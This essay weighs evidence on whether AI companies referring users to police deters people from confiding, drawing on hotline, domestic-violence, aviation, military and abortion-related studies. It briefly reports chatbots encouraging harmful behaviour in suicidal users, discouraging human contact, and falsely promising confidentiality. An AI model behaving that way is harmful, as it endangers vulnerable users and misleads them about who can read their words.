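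Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study that didn't rely on memory. People reported suicidal thoughts on an app and spoke to an interviewer by telephone less than 24 hours later. Nearly 60% then denied having such thoughts. Some may have felt better by the time of the call, but the result also fits the idea that people admit more to a screen than to a person who might react.

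### Crisis lines that can call the police

Some crisis lines may call the police if they judge the risk of suicide to be imminent, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Experts and people who had been suicidal told Saltz and Leibowicz that such interventions can go badly, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid calling because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will.

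Miers and Yeh make the same claim about 988, the American suicide and crisis line, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They note that 988 treats the police as a last resort, but argue that the perceived risk of police involvement still keeps some people from calling. They worry that regulation could make people reluctant to turn to chatbots too. Neither work estimates how many people stay away.

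The federal agency that oversees 988 has said that fewer than 2% of calls require emergency services. As with AI referrals, though, a frightened person may think the risk is much higher. A survey of callers couldn't measure the deterrent effect, because it would leave out everyone who decided not to call. The studies of therapy clients similarly leave out people who avoided therapy altogether because they feared being hospitalized.

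### When the report would fall on a partner

For six weeks in spring 2015, people waiting to chat online with the US National Domestic Violence Hotline could fill in a short survey, and about 40% did. In *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) analysed the answers of 2,462 adults seeking help for themselves, 88% of them women.

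Of these survivors, 35% had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared the law would require that person to report what they said. They most often avoided asking relatives and friends (29%) or medical and mental health professionals (28%). Among the 718 who gave details, 19% had asked nobody for help.

The victims' most common fear was that their partner would be arrested. Some expected the partner to come back and take revenge, and others depended on the partner's income. The next most common fear, which almost only women mentioned, was that child protective services would take their children. A few expected to become homeless, or feared that they or their partner would be deported. A woman who describes her husband's threats to an AI assistant could have the same worries.

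Some of these survivors may have feared a law that didn't apply. Most states require health care providers to report injuries from partner violence, but friends and relatives rarely have to report violence between adults. In states that require everyone to report child abuse, they may have to report if a child is involved, since many states count exposure to domestic violence as abuse. Lippy and colleagues suggest that confusion about these rules could explain why some survivors didn't tell friends.

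About 15% of the survivors had asked someone for help and been warned that the person would have to report what they said. Of these 341 survivors, 61% said the warning changed what they shared. A third of those who described the change had left things out or misrepresented them, and 23% had stopped seeking help, either from that person or altogether. Only 2.5% said the warning led them to tell everything so that a report would follow.

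These reactions are much stronger than those in most of the counselling experiments, probably because the survivors had more to lose. But the survivors were also recalling their reactions, whereas several of the experiments measured what people actually said. In their main question, Lippy and colleagues asked whether people had ever held back *because* they feared a report. The 35% who said yes may have had other reasons that mattered more.

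About 8% of the survivors had confided in someone who then reported what they said. Of these, 51% said the report made their situation much worse, and 2% said it made their situation much better. Altogether, 83% said it made things worse or made no difference.

Those figures probably make reports look worse than they are, because everyone in the survey was still contacting a hotline. Suppose reports help 60 out of 100 survivors and harm the other 40. If six of those who were helped and 20 of those who were harmed later contact the hotline, 77% of the people surveyed there will have been harmed by a report. The 35% figure could be too low, since people too frightened of a report to contact even a hotline aren't in the sample. Lippy and colleagues also disclose that they have witnessed and experienced harm from state interventions in domestic violence, and describe how they tried to keep this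 from distorting their analysis.

### Supporting a rule that would keep you quiet

Many survivors support mandatory reporting. In research that Lippy and colleagues review, Jordan and Pritchard found in 2018 that only a small percentage of survivors opposed it outright. Yet nearly two in five would have been less likely to seek help from a shelter if they had known it would report them. In another study, survivors generally supported the law but disagreed about whether a survivor should be able to prevent a report. A woman can want the authorities to catch violent men and still want to decide when they act against her own husband.

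American universities face a similar conflict over sexual assault. Many require most of their staff, including lecturers, to tell a university office about any assault that a student mentions, even if the student asks them not to. Holland, Cortina and Freyd examined the policies of 150 universities in 2018 and found that the great majority had such broad rules, but that there was little research showing the rules help survivors. Supporters argue that the rules stop universities from ignoring complaints and make it easier to spot repeat offenders. Most students favoured the rules in a survey that Mancini and colleagues published in 2016.

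Most students who answer such a survey are judging a rule for other people, so their support doesn't show how many would stay silent after an assault. Polls about AI companies reporting users to the police have the same limitation. A university report usually goes to an administrator first, so it probably frightens people less than a police referral would.

### Pilots with a licence to lose

Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and a new diagnosis can end a career. From November 2019 to August 2021, the neurologist William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed American pilots about whether this made them avoid health care. They recruited people through social media and Air Force medical clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*. Of 3,765 pilots, 2,111 (56%) had avoided care in some way, mainly for fear of losing their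 certificate, according to *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023) by the pilots' union ALPA. The union cautions that the sample included military, corporate and recreational pilots as well as airline pilots.

The overall figure covers behaviour ranging in seriousness from asking for informal medical advice to lying. About 27% had misrepresented or withheld information, and 7% hadn't disclosed a prescription medicine. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* found almost the same overall rate, 55%, among 1,405 Canadian pilots.

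Avoidance was more common among pilots who had more to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 66% of civilians who flew for pay had avoided care, compared with 44% of those who didn't. The figure was 72% among 264 military pilots, according to *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*. Professional pilots also have more frequent medical examinations, and so more occasions to hide something. A general dislike of doctors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a small online survey of American women, 84% of pilots reported some aversion to seeking health care, compared with 28% of women who didn't fly.

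More than half of the military pilots (56%) had sought informal medical care, a form of displacement. A third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed medical evaluation, as had about 15% of civilian pilots. These hidden problems also put passengers and people on the ground at risk.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France* surveyed 1,220 airline pilots anonymously. It found that 28% of them didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate, while 54% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so wouldn't affect their career. Those are intentions, and pilots would have to trust the guarantee before they reported symptoms.

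In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Two weeks earlier a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but nobody told the airline or the aviation authority. French investigators attributed this partly to Lubitz's probable fear of losing his right to fly, and partly to unclear German rules about when a doctor may break confidentiality to protect the public. A call from the doctor could have saved the other 149 people, but if Lubitz had expected such a call, he might never have gone to the doctor.

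### Mothers who kept their appointments

Mandatory reporting also covers child neglect, and poverty can easily look like neglect. For *Concealment and Constraint* (2019), the sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island. Most still used the clinics, schools and social services they needed, but they hid hardship, problems at home and how they disciplined their children from staff who might report them. This also kept staff from learning about problems they might have helped with.

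The LPE Project's *The Maternal Control Complex* quotes another Rhode Island mother, living in extreme poverty, who was afraid to ask for help "because I'm scared that it's gonna work against me."

*Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement* found that mothers were more likely to withdraw from institutions if the father had recently been convicted or jailed, but not if he had been in contact with child protective services or child support enforcement. This is compatible with Fong's interviews, because the study measured whether mothers stayed away, not what they said when they came. A mother who has run out of food may still take her children to the doctor and say that everything at home is fine.

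## What users of AI assistants say they hold back

The mothers Fong interviewed knew that staff at clinics and schools might report them, but people who use AI assistants often know much less about who can read what they type.

### What users think happens to their chats

There are few figures on how much people know about what happens to their AI chats. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026 and found that only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. The survey listed six facts about how companies store, review and disclose conversations, including that employees may read them, and 43% of respondents knew none of them.

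DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chatbot, so it benefits if people worry about the alternatives. It set quotas for age, gender and region in the survey but didn't weight the answers. Recognising a fact on a list is easier than remembering it unprompted, so fewer than 25% may have had subpoenas in mind when they typed. The list didn't include referrals, so the survey doesn't show how many people knew about them.

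In the same survey, 39% had no trust at all in large AI companies to protect their data, and 48% had none in the US government. Distrust is more common than knowledge of how chats can be accessed, so many people suspect that their chats aren't safe but don't know who could see them or how.

People who confide in AI are divided about its privacy. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a group that makes up about 27% of adults online. When asked how much they trusted that their conversations were private and confidential, 31% answered "completely" or "quite a lot", 43% "somewhat" or "a little", and 22% "not at all".

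### Confiding in something they don't trust

Many people confide in AI assistants despite distrusting them. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 39% said they tell AI things they would not tell other people, and 73% agreed that they are open and honest with it. DuckDuckGo found that 32% of AI users, and 43% of parents who use AI, had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist.

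In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch among 300 American ChatGPT users. Eighty-two percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

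Researchers call this gap between stated concern and actual sharing the *privacy paradox*. The figures from Tran and colleagues probably exaggerate it, because someone who asks how much vitamin D to take has discussed health without revealing anything sensitive. A person who believes that chats are sensitive can ask about vitamins and leave out an addiction without contradicting that belief.

Rainie and Husser also broke down their results by how much people use AI.

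| | Light users | Moderate users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust "completely" or "quite a lot" that chats are private | 8% | 24% | 47% |
| Tell AI things they would not tell other people | 14% | 34% | 53% |
| Say they are open and honest with AI | 46% | 69% | 84% |

This pattern would be a chilling effect if distrust made people use AI less and tell it less. But using AI and confiding in it could also increase trust. People who spend hours with an assistant may come to trust it because nothing bad has happened, or may decide it must be private because they have already told it so much. Age could also explain part of the pattern, since respondents under 45 were both more trusting and more likely to share secrets.

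Stated concern is also a poor guide to what a particular person will share. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used the answers of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Tran and colleagues, to test whether AI models could predict each person's choices about sharing data. The best model was right about 40% of the time, even when given the person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI. Attitudes alone were often not the most useful predictor. However, the choices were also questionnaire answers, so the study did not compare people's stated attitudes with what they actually typed.

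### People who came to AI to avoid consequences

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. They had more at stake than respondents to general surveys, many of whom have nothing risky to say. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts during that year, and one in ten had stayed overnight in a psychiatric unit. Most (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

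The reason participants ticked most often for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53%). Forty-three people (21%) had been afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was looking after a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to watch him if the participant went into hospital.

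These 43 people were already turning to AI when telling a professional seemed dangerous. They would lose more than other users if they came to believe that the assistant might also report them to the authorities. But only 6% of the whole sample named fear of the consequences or distrust of the health system as their most important reason for using AI, so most would still have had a reason to use it if therapists never reported anyone.

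About 16% said AI was their only source of mental health support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is only about 23 people, but if they stopped confiding in AI, they might confide in nobody.

Their silence would deprive some people of help and spare others bad advice, depending on how the assistant responded to them. Of the 107 participants who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it did so often or almost every time. Yet two-thirds of those who had actively thought about killing themselves had received at least one of three dangerous responses: the AI had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to people, or reinforced an unrealistic belief. Participants were reporting from memory and didn't say which chatbot they had used.

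### Promised confidentiality and unwanted rescue

Some chatbots tell users that what they say is confidential. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants who had received such a promise whether an AI should make one, and found no consensus. People who reported more of these promises also relied more heavily on AI (a correlation of 0.28). The promises may have encouraged reliance, or people who use AI as a therapist may be more likely to ask for them.

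A chatbot usually can't keep a promise of confidentiality, and Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers not to make one and to state the actual limits. Participants seemed to want that too. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of being open about privacy limitations at 4.34, above noticing a crisis (4.16) and emotional warmth (3.99). But some people who want to know the limits might still stop talking once they learn them.

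In the study's closest question to referral, participants ranked six possible chatbot replies to an imagined user who says, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it." The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

Varadarajan and colleagues then calculated how strongly each participant preferred the three replies that gave resources or brought in a human over the three that continued the conversation. Scores can range from −3 to +3, with positive scores indicating a preference for resources and human contact.

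| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Some suicidal thoughts | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of risk | +0.07 |

The people most likely to need an intervention were the least enthusiastic about one. They may know from experience what a hospital admission is like, or they may value being heard more than receiving a phone number they already have. The human in these replies could be a counsellor, so the result doesn't measure fear of the police. But it suggests that a policy that seems reassuring to the average user could look threatening to the person it is meant to protect.

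Some people in distress may want to be noticed. Before the survey, the same researchers analysed Reddit posts about AI and mental health. One person wondered whether writing something very direct would make a human step in, and whether they could reach someone by phone without doing that. A user like this might say more if they expected a response, just as a few of the domestic violence survivors said more when somebody warned them about reporting.

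### Questions about abortion

In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and about a dozen states now ban it, so a question to a chatbot can seem safe in one state and incriminating in another. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women and 4 non-binary people who had used chatbots for information about sexual or reproductive health. Nine of the 18 lived in states that ban abortion, and the other nine in states where it is legal.

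Nine of the 18 worried that the government might access or monitor such conversations. Some were thinking of subpoenas, but others imagined something closer to a referral. A woman in Texas thought that certain prompts might raise red flags and that the company could use her internet address to trace them to her state. A woman in Tennessee said that anyone searching for abortion where it is banned "should assume that those data are going straight to the authorities".

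OpenAI's published criteria for referring users to the police concern violence against other people, so they don't support that assumption. But a court could still order the company to hand over the same conversation. Someone deciding whether to type a question has little reason to care whether the police would get it through a referral or a court order.

Six of the nine participants in states with abortion bans said they avoided asking chatbots about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk. Two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five had asked or would ask, and four would not. The sample is so small that chance could explain the difference, and some participants were describing what they would do rather than what they had done. Still, several participants named the law as their reason without being given a list to choose from.

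Two people did share sensitive details about abortions. One, in Indiana, where abortion is banned, gave a chatbot her location to find a clinic for a friend. The other, in Ohio, described her symptoms during an abortion at home and asked when she should worry about the bleeding. If she had left out the details to protect herself, she would have received vaguer advice about a possible emergency.

Some people who had broken no law were also afraid. A participant in Washington State, where abortion is legal, worried that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later miscarried, somebody might conclude that she had ended the pregnancy. A woman in Tennessee said she had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage "but I didn't because I didn't want to share that". She didn't say whom she was hiding it from, so her reason may have had nothing to do with the police. She had rated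 her concern about AI and privacy at only 2 out of 10, so a survey of general attitudes would have classed her as unworried.

Of the 18 participants, 15 had deliberately withheld something, such as a name, an age or a detail of their health. Many turned a personal question into a general one and accepted a more general answer. Few did anything more technical. A participant in Virginia, where abortion is legal, took the most elaborate precautions, opening a separate account and hiding their connection to ask about period cramps.

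### AI partners

For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults in Asia, Europe and North America who had dated AI partners, on platforms ranging from ChatGPT to services built for companionship. Participants became less guarded as the relationships grew more intimate, and some of the AI partners encouraged them to reveal personal details.

Despite the intimacy, some participants feared that other people would see their conversations or that the platform was monitoring them. They kept their own and other people's identities out of the chats, and kept the relationship separate from their other online activity. Unlike leaving a question about miscarriage unasked, these precautions let users stay candid about their feelings while making it harder for anyone to connect those feelings to a person.

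The people most attached to their AI partners may be missing from the study. Some potential participants asked their AI partner first, and several then decided against taking part. Others were ashamed to talk about the relationship. Both groups may have been more open with their AI than the people interviewed, or more afraid of exposure.

### Police, leaks, employers and family

The word "privacy" covers largely unrelated fears. Kaleva and colleagues counted several of them separately, and one person could mention more than one.

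| Fear | Participants, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Legal trouble over abortion | 12 |
| Companies selling data or targeting advertisements | 12 |
| Government access or surveillance | 9 |
| Wrong conclusions about their health or choices | 6 |
| Use of their information to train AI models | 4 |
| Harassment by opponents of abortion | 3 |
| Damage at work | 2 |

At least as many participants worried about commercial use of their data as about the government. Some said they would find an advertisement for a sexually transmitted disease test offensive or creepy, yet most still asked about such subjects. The possibility of prosecution, however, led people to avoid one subject altogether.

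For some users, a relative who picks up an unlocked phone may be a greater threat than a police officer. DuckDuckGo's respondents were telling chatbots things they had kept from parents and friends. One person Kaleva and colleagues interviewed shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. The participant found it funny, but a similar disclosure could endanger someone planning to leave a violent husband.

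A measure that addresses one fear may do nothing for another. Opting out of model training doesn't stop a reviewer from reading a flagged conversation, and a narrow referral policy doesn't prevent a leak. Deleting a chat may hide it from a husband but leave the company's copy in place, as 15 of the 18 participants suspected. If a company improved its security and users then disclosed more, it would have learned little about whether they feared the police.

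Tran and colleagues tried to separate these fears with an experiment. Each of their 300 participants read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the conversations (such as a hospital, technology company, insurer or government agency) and for what purpose (such as advertising, research or fighting terrorism).

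Users' consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details mattered, but neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference. The interviews about abortion, where the recipient mattered a great deal, seem to contradict this, but the scenarios described sharing in general and did not ask participants to imagine that a particular confession could get them arrested. Participants might also have taken "a government agency" to mean statisticians rather than police.

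The experiment's results still count against referring users to the police. A company can't make a referral anonymous, because the police need to know whom to look for. It can only seek consent, by explaining the policy before users type, and few would think they had consented to a privacy policy they hadn't read.

Leaks also make it harder to detect a chilling effect in usage records. Tran and colleagues note that in August 2025 researchers found Google listing ChatGPT conversations that users had accidentally made public, including medical records and passport numbers. OpenAI published its statement about police referrals the same month. If users became more guarded that autumn about their debts and illnesses as well as about violence, the leak would be a more likely cause than the statement.

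### Should companies have to tell the police?

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge gave Canadians more reason than most to think about AI assistants reporting their users. In March 2026, a month after the shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports the survey, whose sample was weighted to represent the country.

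| | Yes, even if only potentially illegal | Yes, if illegal | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 32% | 45% | 9% | 15% |
| Men 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Men 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
| Men 55 and over | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women 55 and over | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

About three-quarters of Canadians supported some duty to report. Taken literally, the duty in the question goes far beyond what OpenAI does. It would cover someone who admits to buying drugs or cheating on taxes, and an American version would cover abortion in states that ban it. Respondents who had just been thinking about a mass shooting probably had violence in mind. The large group who chose "if illegal" may have wanted a stricter standard than suspicion, but a company reading a chat often can't tell whether a crime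 has occurred.

A reader poll by The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news site, used a narrower question. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected* (El Shennawy, 2026) reported that 77% of the subscribers who responded would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, while 10% would not. The poll is not representative, because it reached only paying subscribers who chose to answer. Its result agrees with the national figure partly by coincidence, since the two questions describe different duties.

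The reader poll is more useful for showing that people can support a duty to report while distrusting the companies involved. Fewer than 1% of respondents "greatly" trusted technology giants or social media companies with their personal information. At least 76% must therefore have supported the duty without greatly trusting the kind of company that would carry it out. One reader was "uneasy" about letting the companies decide what counts as an imminent threat.

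### Backing the rule and keeping quiet

Some support for reporting comes from people who have little to lose by it. In the Canadian poll, adults aged 55 and over were much more willing than younger adults to have companies report conversations that were only potentially illegal. In Rainie and Husser's American survey, about 37% of adults under 50 used AI for emotional or social purposes, compared with about 15% of those aged 50 and over. If Canadians are similar, the older adults who most support such reporting are also the least likely to have confided in a chatbot.

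The same person can also support reporting and keep quiet, as some domestic violence survivors did. A man who would pay $10,000 to avoid a visit from the police may still vote for a duty to report, because it might protect him from a stranger with a gun. But when he is furious with his brother and wants to write about it, he closes the chat. He knows that he won't hurt anyone, so he sees no public benefit in letting a reviewer read his message, and all the harm from a mistake would fall on him.

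Separate polls can't show how many people want companies to report threats but would also hold back from an assistant because of it. If 77% of adults supported a duty to report and 40% would hide a violent thought from an assistant because of it, the share who do both could be anywhere from 17% to 40%. To find out, a poll would have to ask the same people both questions.

The people a reporting duty is meant to catch can make the same calculation as the angry brother, and they have more reason to. Someone planning an attack could sincerely want the police to know about other attackers.

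### Does continued disclosure disprove a chill?

Millions of people still tell AI assistants things they tell nobody else, which suggests that fear of being reported has little effect. Surveys also show that distrust alone doesn't silence everyone. Among Rainie and Husser's respondents, 39% had little or no trust that their chats were private, but 73% said they were open and honest. The two groups must overlap by at least 12% of the sample, so roughly three in ten of the distrustful respondents, and probably many more, consider themselves candid.

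Fear of being reported could silence people about particular subjects even if they talk freely about others. Suppose a woman tells an assistant about her debts, her drinking and her affair, but not that she has thought about stabbing her husband. She could truthfully say that she tells AI things she wouldn't tell other people, and she might well call herself open and honest. Her answers would count as evidence against a chilling effect, even though she had left out the one thing that might lead to a referral.

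In interviews by Kaleva and colleagues, 15 of the 18 participants were comfortable with, or neutral about, using chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health, and 15 had withheld information. At least 12 must therefore have withheld information despite being comfortable or neutral, so the combination was common in this small group. Those who withheld information hadn't stopped using the chatbot, and most would have told a pollster that they didn't mind using it.

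Overall figures can also understate how much the risk of being reported deters users who know about it, when many others don't know. In an invented example, 40% of users would confide a secret if they had no fear of the authorities. A quarter of all users know that the police can obtain chats, and half of those in this group who would otherwise confide keep quiet as a result. The share who confide falls only to 35%, which looks like a healthy level of trust. If everyone learned what the informed quarter knows and reacted the same way, it would fall to 20%. Today's openness may therefore not last as stories about referrals spread.

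Users also leave things out for reasons other than fear. A user may not mention a violent thought because she is ashamed of it, because it has passed, or because it is irrelevant to her request. Many people also omit names and ages out of habit, with no particular reader in mind. Privacy attitudes predict individual choices poorly, so a rise in the share of people who say they are worried wouldn't show that they had become more guarded.

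If people who knew about referrals and had something that might trigger one told the assistant as much as similar people who didn't know, that would be strong evidence against a chilling effect. None of these studies makes that comparison. Rainie and Husser's survey has 80 questions, including one about trust in confidentiality and one about secrets, but none about whether people leave something out because the company might report it.

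A better survey would first ask people whether they have decided not to tell an assistant something, without asking what it is. It would let them give their reason in their own words before offering a list, because a list that mentions the police could suggest that reason to them. It would ask what they know about referrals only after that. It would also need to include people who have never confided in an assistant or have stopped doing so, whom surveys of current users leave out.

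## Programmes that limit reporting to encourage disclosure

An institution that wants to hear about problems can promise not to punish or report the people who mention them. The US government makes a similar promise to pilots who report their own flying errors, the US military to victims of sexual assault, and a German treatment network to people who are sexually attracted to children. AI companies could borrow parts of all three arrangements.

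### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Many American pilots hide illness from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground them for it. The FAA has taken a different approach to flying errors, for which it set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided it would learn more if the reports went to the space agency NASA, which can't fine or ground anybody.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form with a strip for name and contact details. NASA staff can use these details to ask the pilot questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA, nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

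The FAA may still hear about the error from somebody else, such as an air traffic controller. The returned strip then serves as a receipt. The FAA can record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
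- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

NASA doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents to it. It sends reports about crimes, such as a pilot's confession to smuggling drugs, to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the names attached. Reports about accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, also with names attached.

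Boldmethod, an aviation training company, puts the total since April 1976 at more than 1.5 million reports, an average of at least 30,000 a year. People in aviation are clearly willing to describe their own errors to an agency that can't punish them. The total doesn't show how many errors they would have described without the protection, or how many accidents the reports prevented, and some pilots probably file mainly to get the receipt. A good test would compare how often pilots reported errors that radar had recorded automatically when they qualified for the waiver and when they didn't. But NASA doesn't keep the names, so researchers can't match reports to pilots.

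Pilots may hide illness and admit errors partly because only the errors come with protection, but the two also differ in whether the danger has passed. A wrong turn is over by the time the pilot reports it, whereas a pilot with severe untreated depression may fly again tomorrow, and the FAA could hardly promise to ignore that. Violent thoughts are more like the depression, because the danger may still lie ahead.

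### Victims who decide whether to start an investigation

A victim of sexual assault in the US armed forces can make an unrestricted report, which allows an investigation, or a restricted one, which gives access to medical care and support without an investigation. In the year to September 2025, victims filed 3,574 restricted reports, according to the Department of War's *FY25 Appendix D*. Of these, 598 (17%) became unrestricted reports during the year or the three months after.

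For those 598, a confidential conversation led to an official report. But some of the 3,574 would have made an unrestricted report straight away if that had been the only option, while others would have told no authority at all. The restricted option increased the number of cases investigators could pursue if fewer than 17% would have reported openly, and reduced it if more would have, at least until further victims convert their reports in later years. The military can't tell which happened, because it offers the choice to everyone.

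The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026) gives the longer trend.

| Year to September | Reports that stayed restricted | Unrestricted reports | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,499 | 4,584 | 25% |
| 2021 | 2,510 | 6,356 | 28% |
| 2025 | 2,976 | 5,022 | 37% |

Since 2021, restricted reports have risen while unrestricted ones have fallen by a fifth. Victims may be switching to restricted reports, which would help them keep control but leave more attackers uninvestigated. There may also have been fewer assaults.

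The department estimates from a confidential survey that about 33% of victims reported their assault in 2025, up from 25% in 2023. Reports by service members fell from 7,266 to 6,843, and the rate rose only because the estimated number of victims fell more steeply, from about 29,000 to 20,500. Protect Our Defenders' *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026), a statement from a group that represents survivors, warns that the figures may reflect fear of reporting rather than fewer assaults. If that fear also made people less candid in the survey, the reporting rate would look higher than it is. The rate also mixes two periods, since the reports can concern an assault at any point in someone's service, while the survey covers a single year.

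Even with a confidential option, about two-thirds of victims told no military authority. Their most common reasons included believing that nothing would happen and that the incident wasn't serious enough, according to MyChesCo's *Military Assault Estimates Fall, but Most Cases Go Unreported*. Confidentiality can't address either belief. It might help with another common reason, fear of a backlash from colleagues, but only 41% of women trusted the military to protect their privacy after an assault.

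Restricted reporting gives control to the person who has been harmed, so it is a better model for an AI user whose husband threatens her than for one who is thinking of attacking his wife.

### Anonymous treatment in Germany

In Maryland, men who had abused children stopped coming to a clinic once its psychiatrists had to report them. German law lets such men discuss past offences in treatment without legal consequences. Since 2005, Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which began at the Charité hospital in Berlin, has offered anonymous therapy to people attracted to children. *Dunkelfeld*, or "dark field", refers to crimes that never enter official records. The project turns away anyone under investigation but accepts people who admit to undetected abuse.

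Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, report that the project assessed 1,006 people between April 2005 and December 2016. They followed up 56 men, on average six years after treatment. Before treatment, 47 of the 56 had abused a child, used images of abuse, or both, but the justice system knew about only 15 of them. The other 32 had told therapists they had offended, which the authorities didn't know.

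It is less clear whether the men needed anonymity to come forward. König (2025) points out in *The German ‘Dunkelfeld’ Approach* that all the patients in a related Swiss programme gave their personal details voluntarily. Ordinary medical confidentiality may have been enough for them, though anyone who insisted on anonymity may have stayed away.

The evidence on reoffending is disputed. Of the 26 men who had abused a child before treatment, two said they had done so again. None of the men without such a history reported a first offence. With so few men, the true rate of reoffending could be from about 2% to 24%. Among those who had used abuse images, 89% did so again, although the material was less severe.

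König, a researcher in Dortmund, argues that these figures can't show whether the project prevents crime. The project had no untreated group for comparison, and the men had reasons to understate what they had done. Of 126 people who completed treatment, 70 are missing from the results, 40 of them because the project had no contact details. People who drop out of contact are more likely to reoffend. Anonymity stops researchers from checking criminal records, and can stop therapists from working with the police when a child is in acute danger, even though German law would then allow them to break confidentiality.

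König also raises the possibility that treatment does harm. In other research, intensive treatment of low-risk offenders increased reoffending. Of the 56 men, 48 reported new or continuing offences or similar behaviour, but König accepts that without a comparison group this figure can't show whether treatment helped or harmed.

A published reply, *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the ‘Dunkelfeld’*, defends using self-reports because official records miss so much abuse. Official records do miss a lot, but self-reports can also miss abuse. Beier and colleagues expected an outside evaluation with a randomised trial by the end of 2025. Even a trial based on self-reports could be informative, provided that treated and untreated men were equally honest.

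OpenAI has adopted a small part of this approach. When someone tries to find child abuse material, ChatGPT will explain the consequences and point to specialist help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps the support available. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Unlike the German patients, these users learn that help exists at the same moment they learn that the company has noticed them.

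### Alternatives to calling the police

AI companies and legislators can limit police referrals or soften their effects in several ways. The three programmes provide some evidence for most of these methods, but none tested its rules on people planning an attack.

| Choice | Closest evidence | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a narrow threshold | NASA states in advance what it will pass on | Few pilots are hiding a planned crime |
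| Have people review each case | NASA screens reports before passing any on | Nobody compared this with automatic screening |
| Send suicidal users to crisis support | Restricted reports offer care without an investigation | The danger comes from another person |
| Alert a contact the user has chosen | Military victims control whether an investigation starts | A contact can't provide medical care |
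| Notify the user after a referral | None | |
| Restrict the use of chats in court | The FAA can't punish pilots on the basis of NASA reports | The protection excludes crimes |

A human reviewer can catch the software's mistakes, but may also have a stake in the outcome. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) describes two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks, one about a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Anthropic had good reason to take that seriously, but it was judging a threat against itself. A company could copy NASA's role by sending flagged chats to an outside reviewer with the names removed, and attaching the user's identity only if the reviewer recommended a referral. This would cause some delay, and one more stranger would read the chat.

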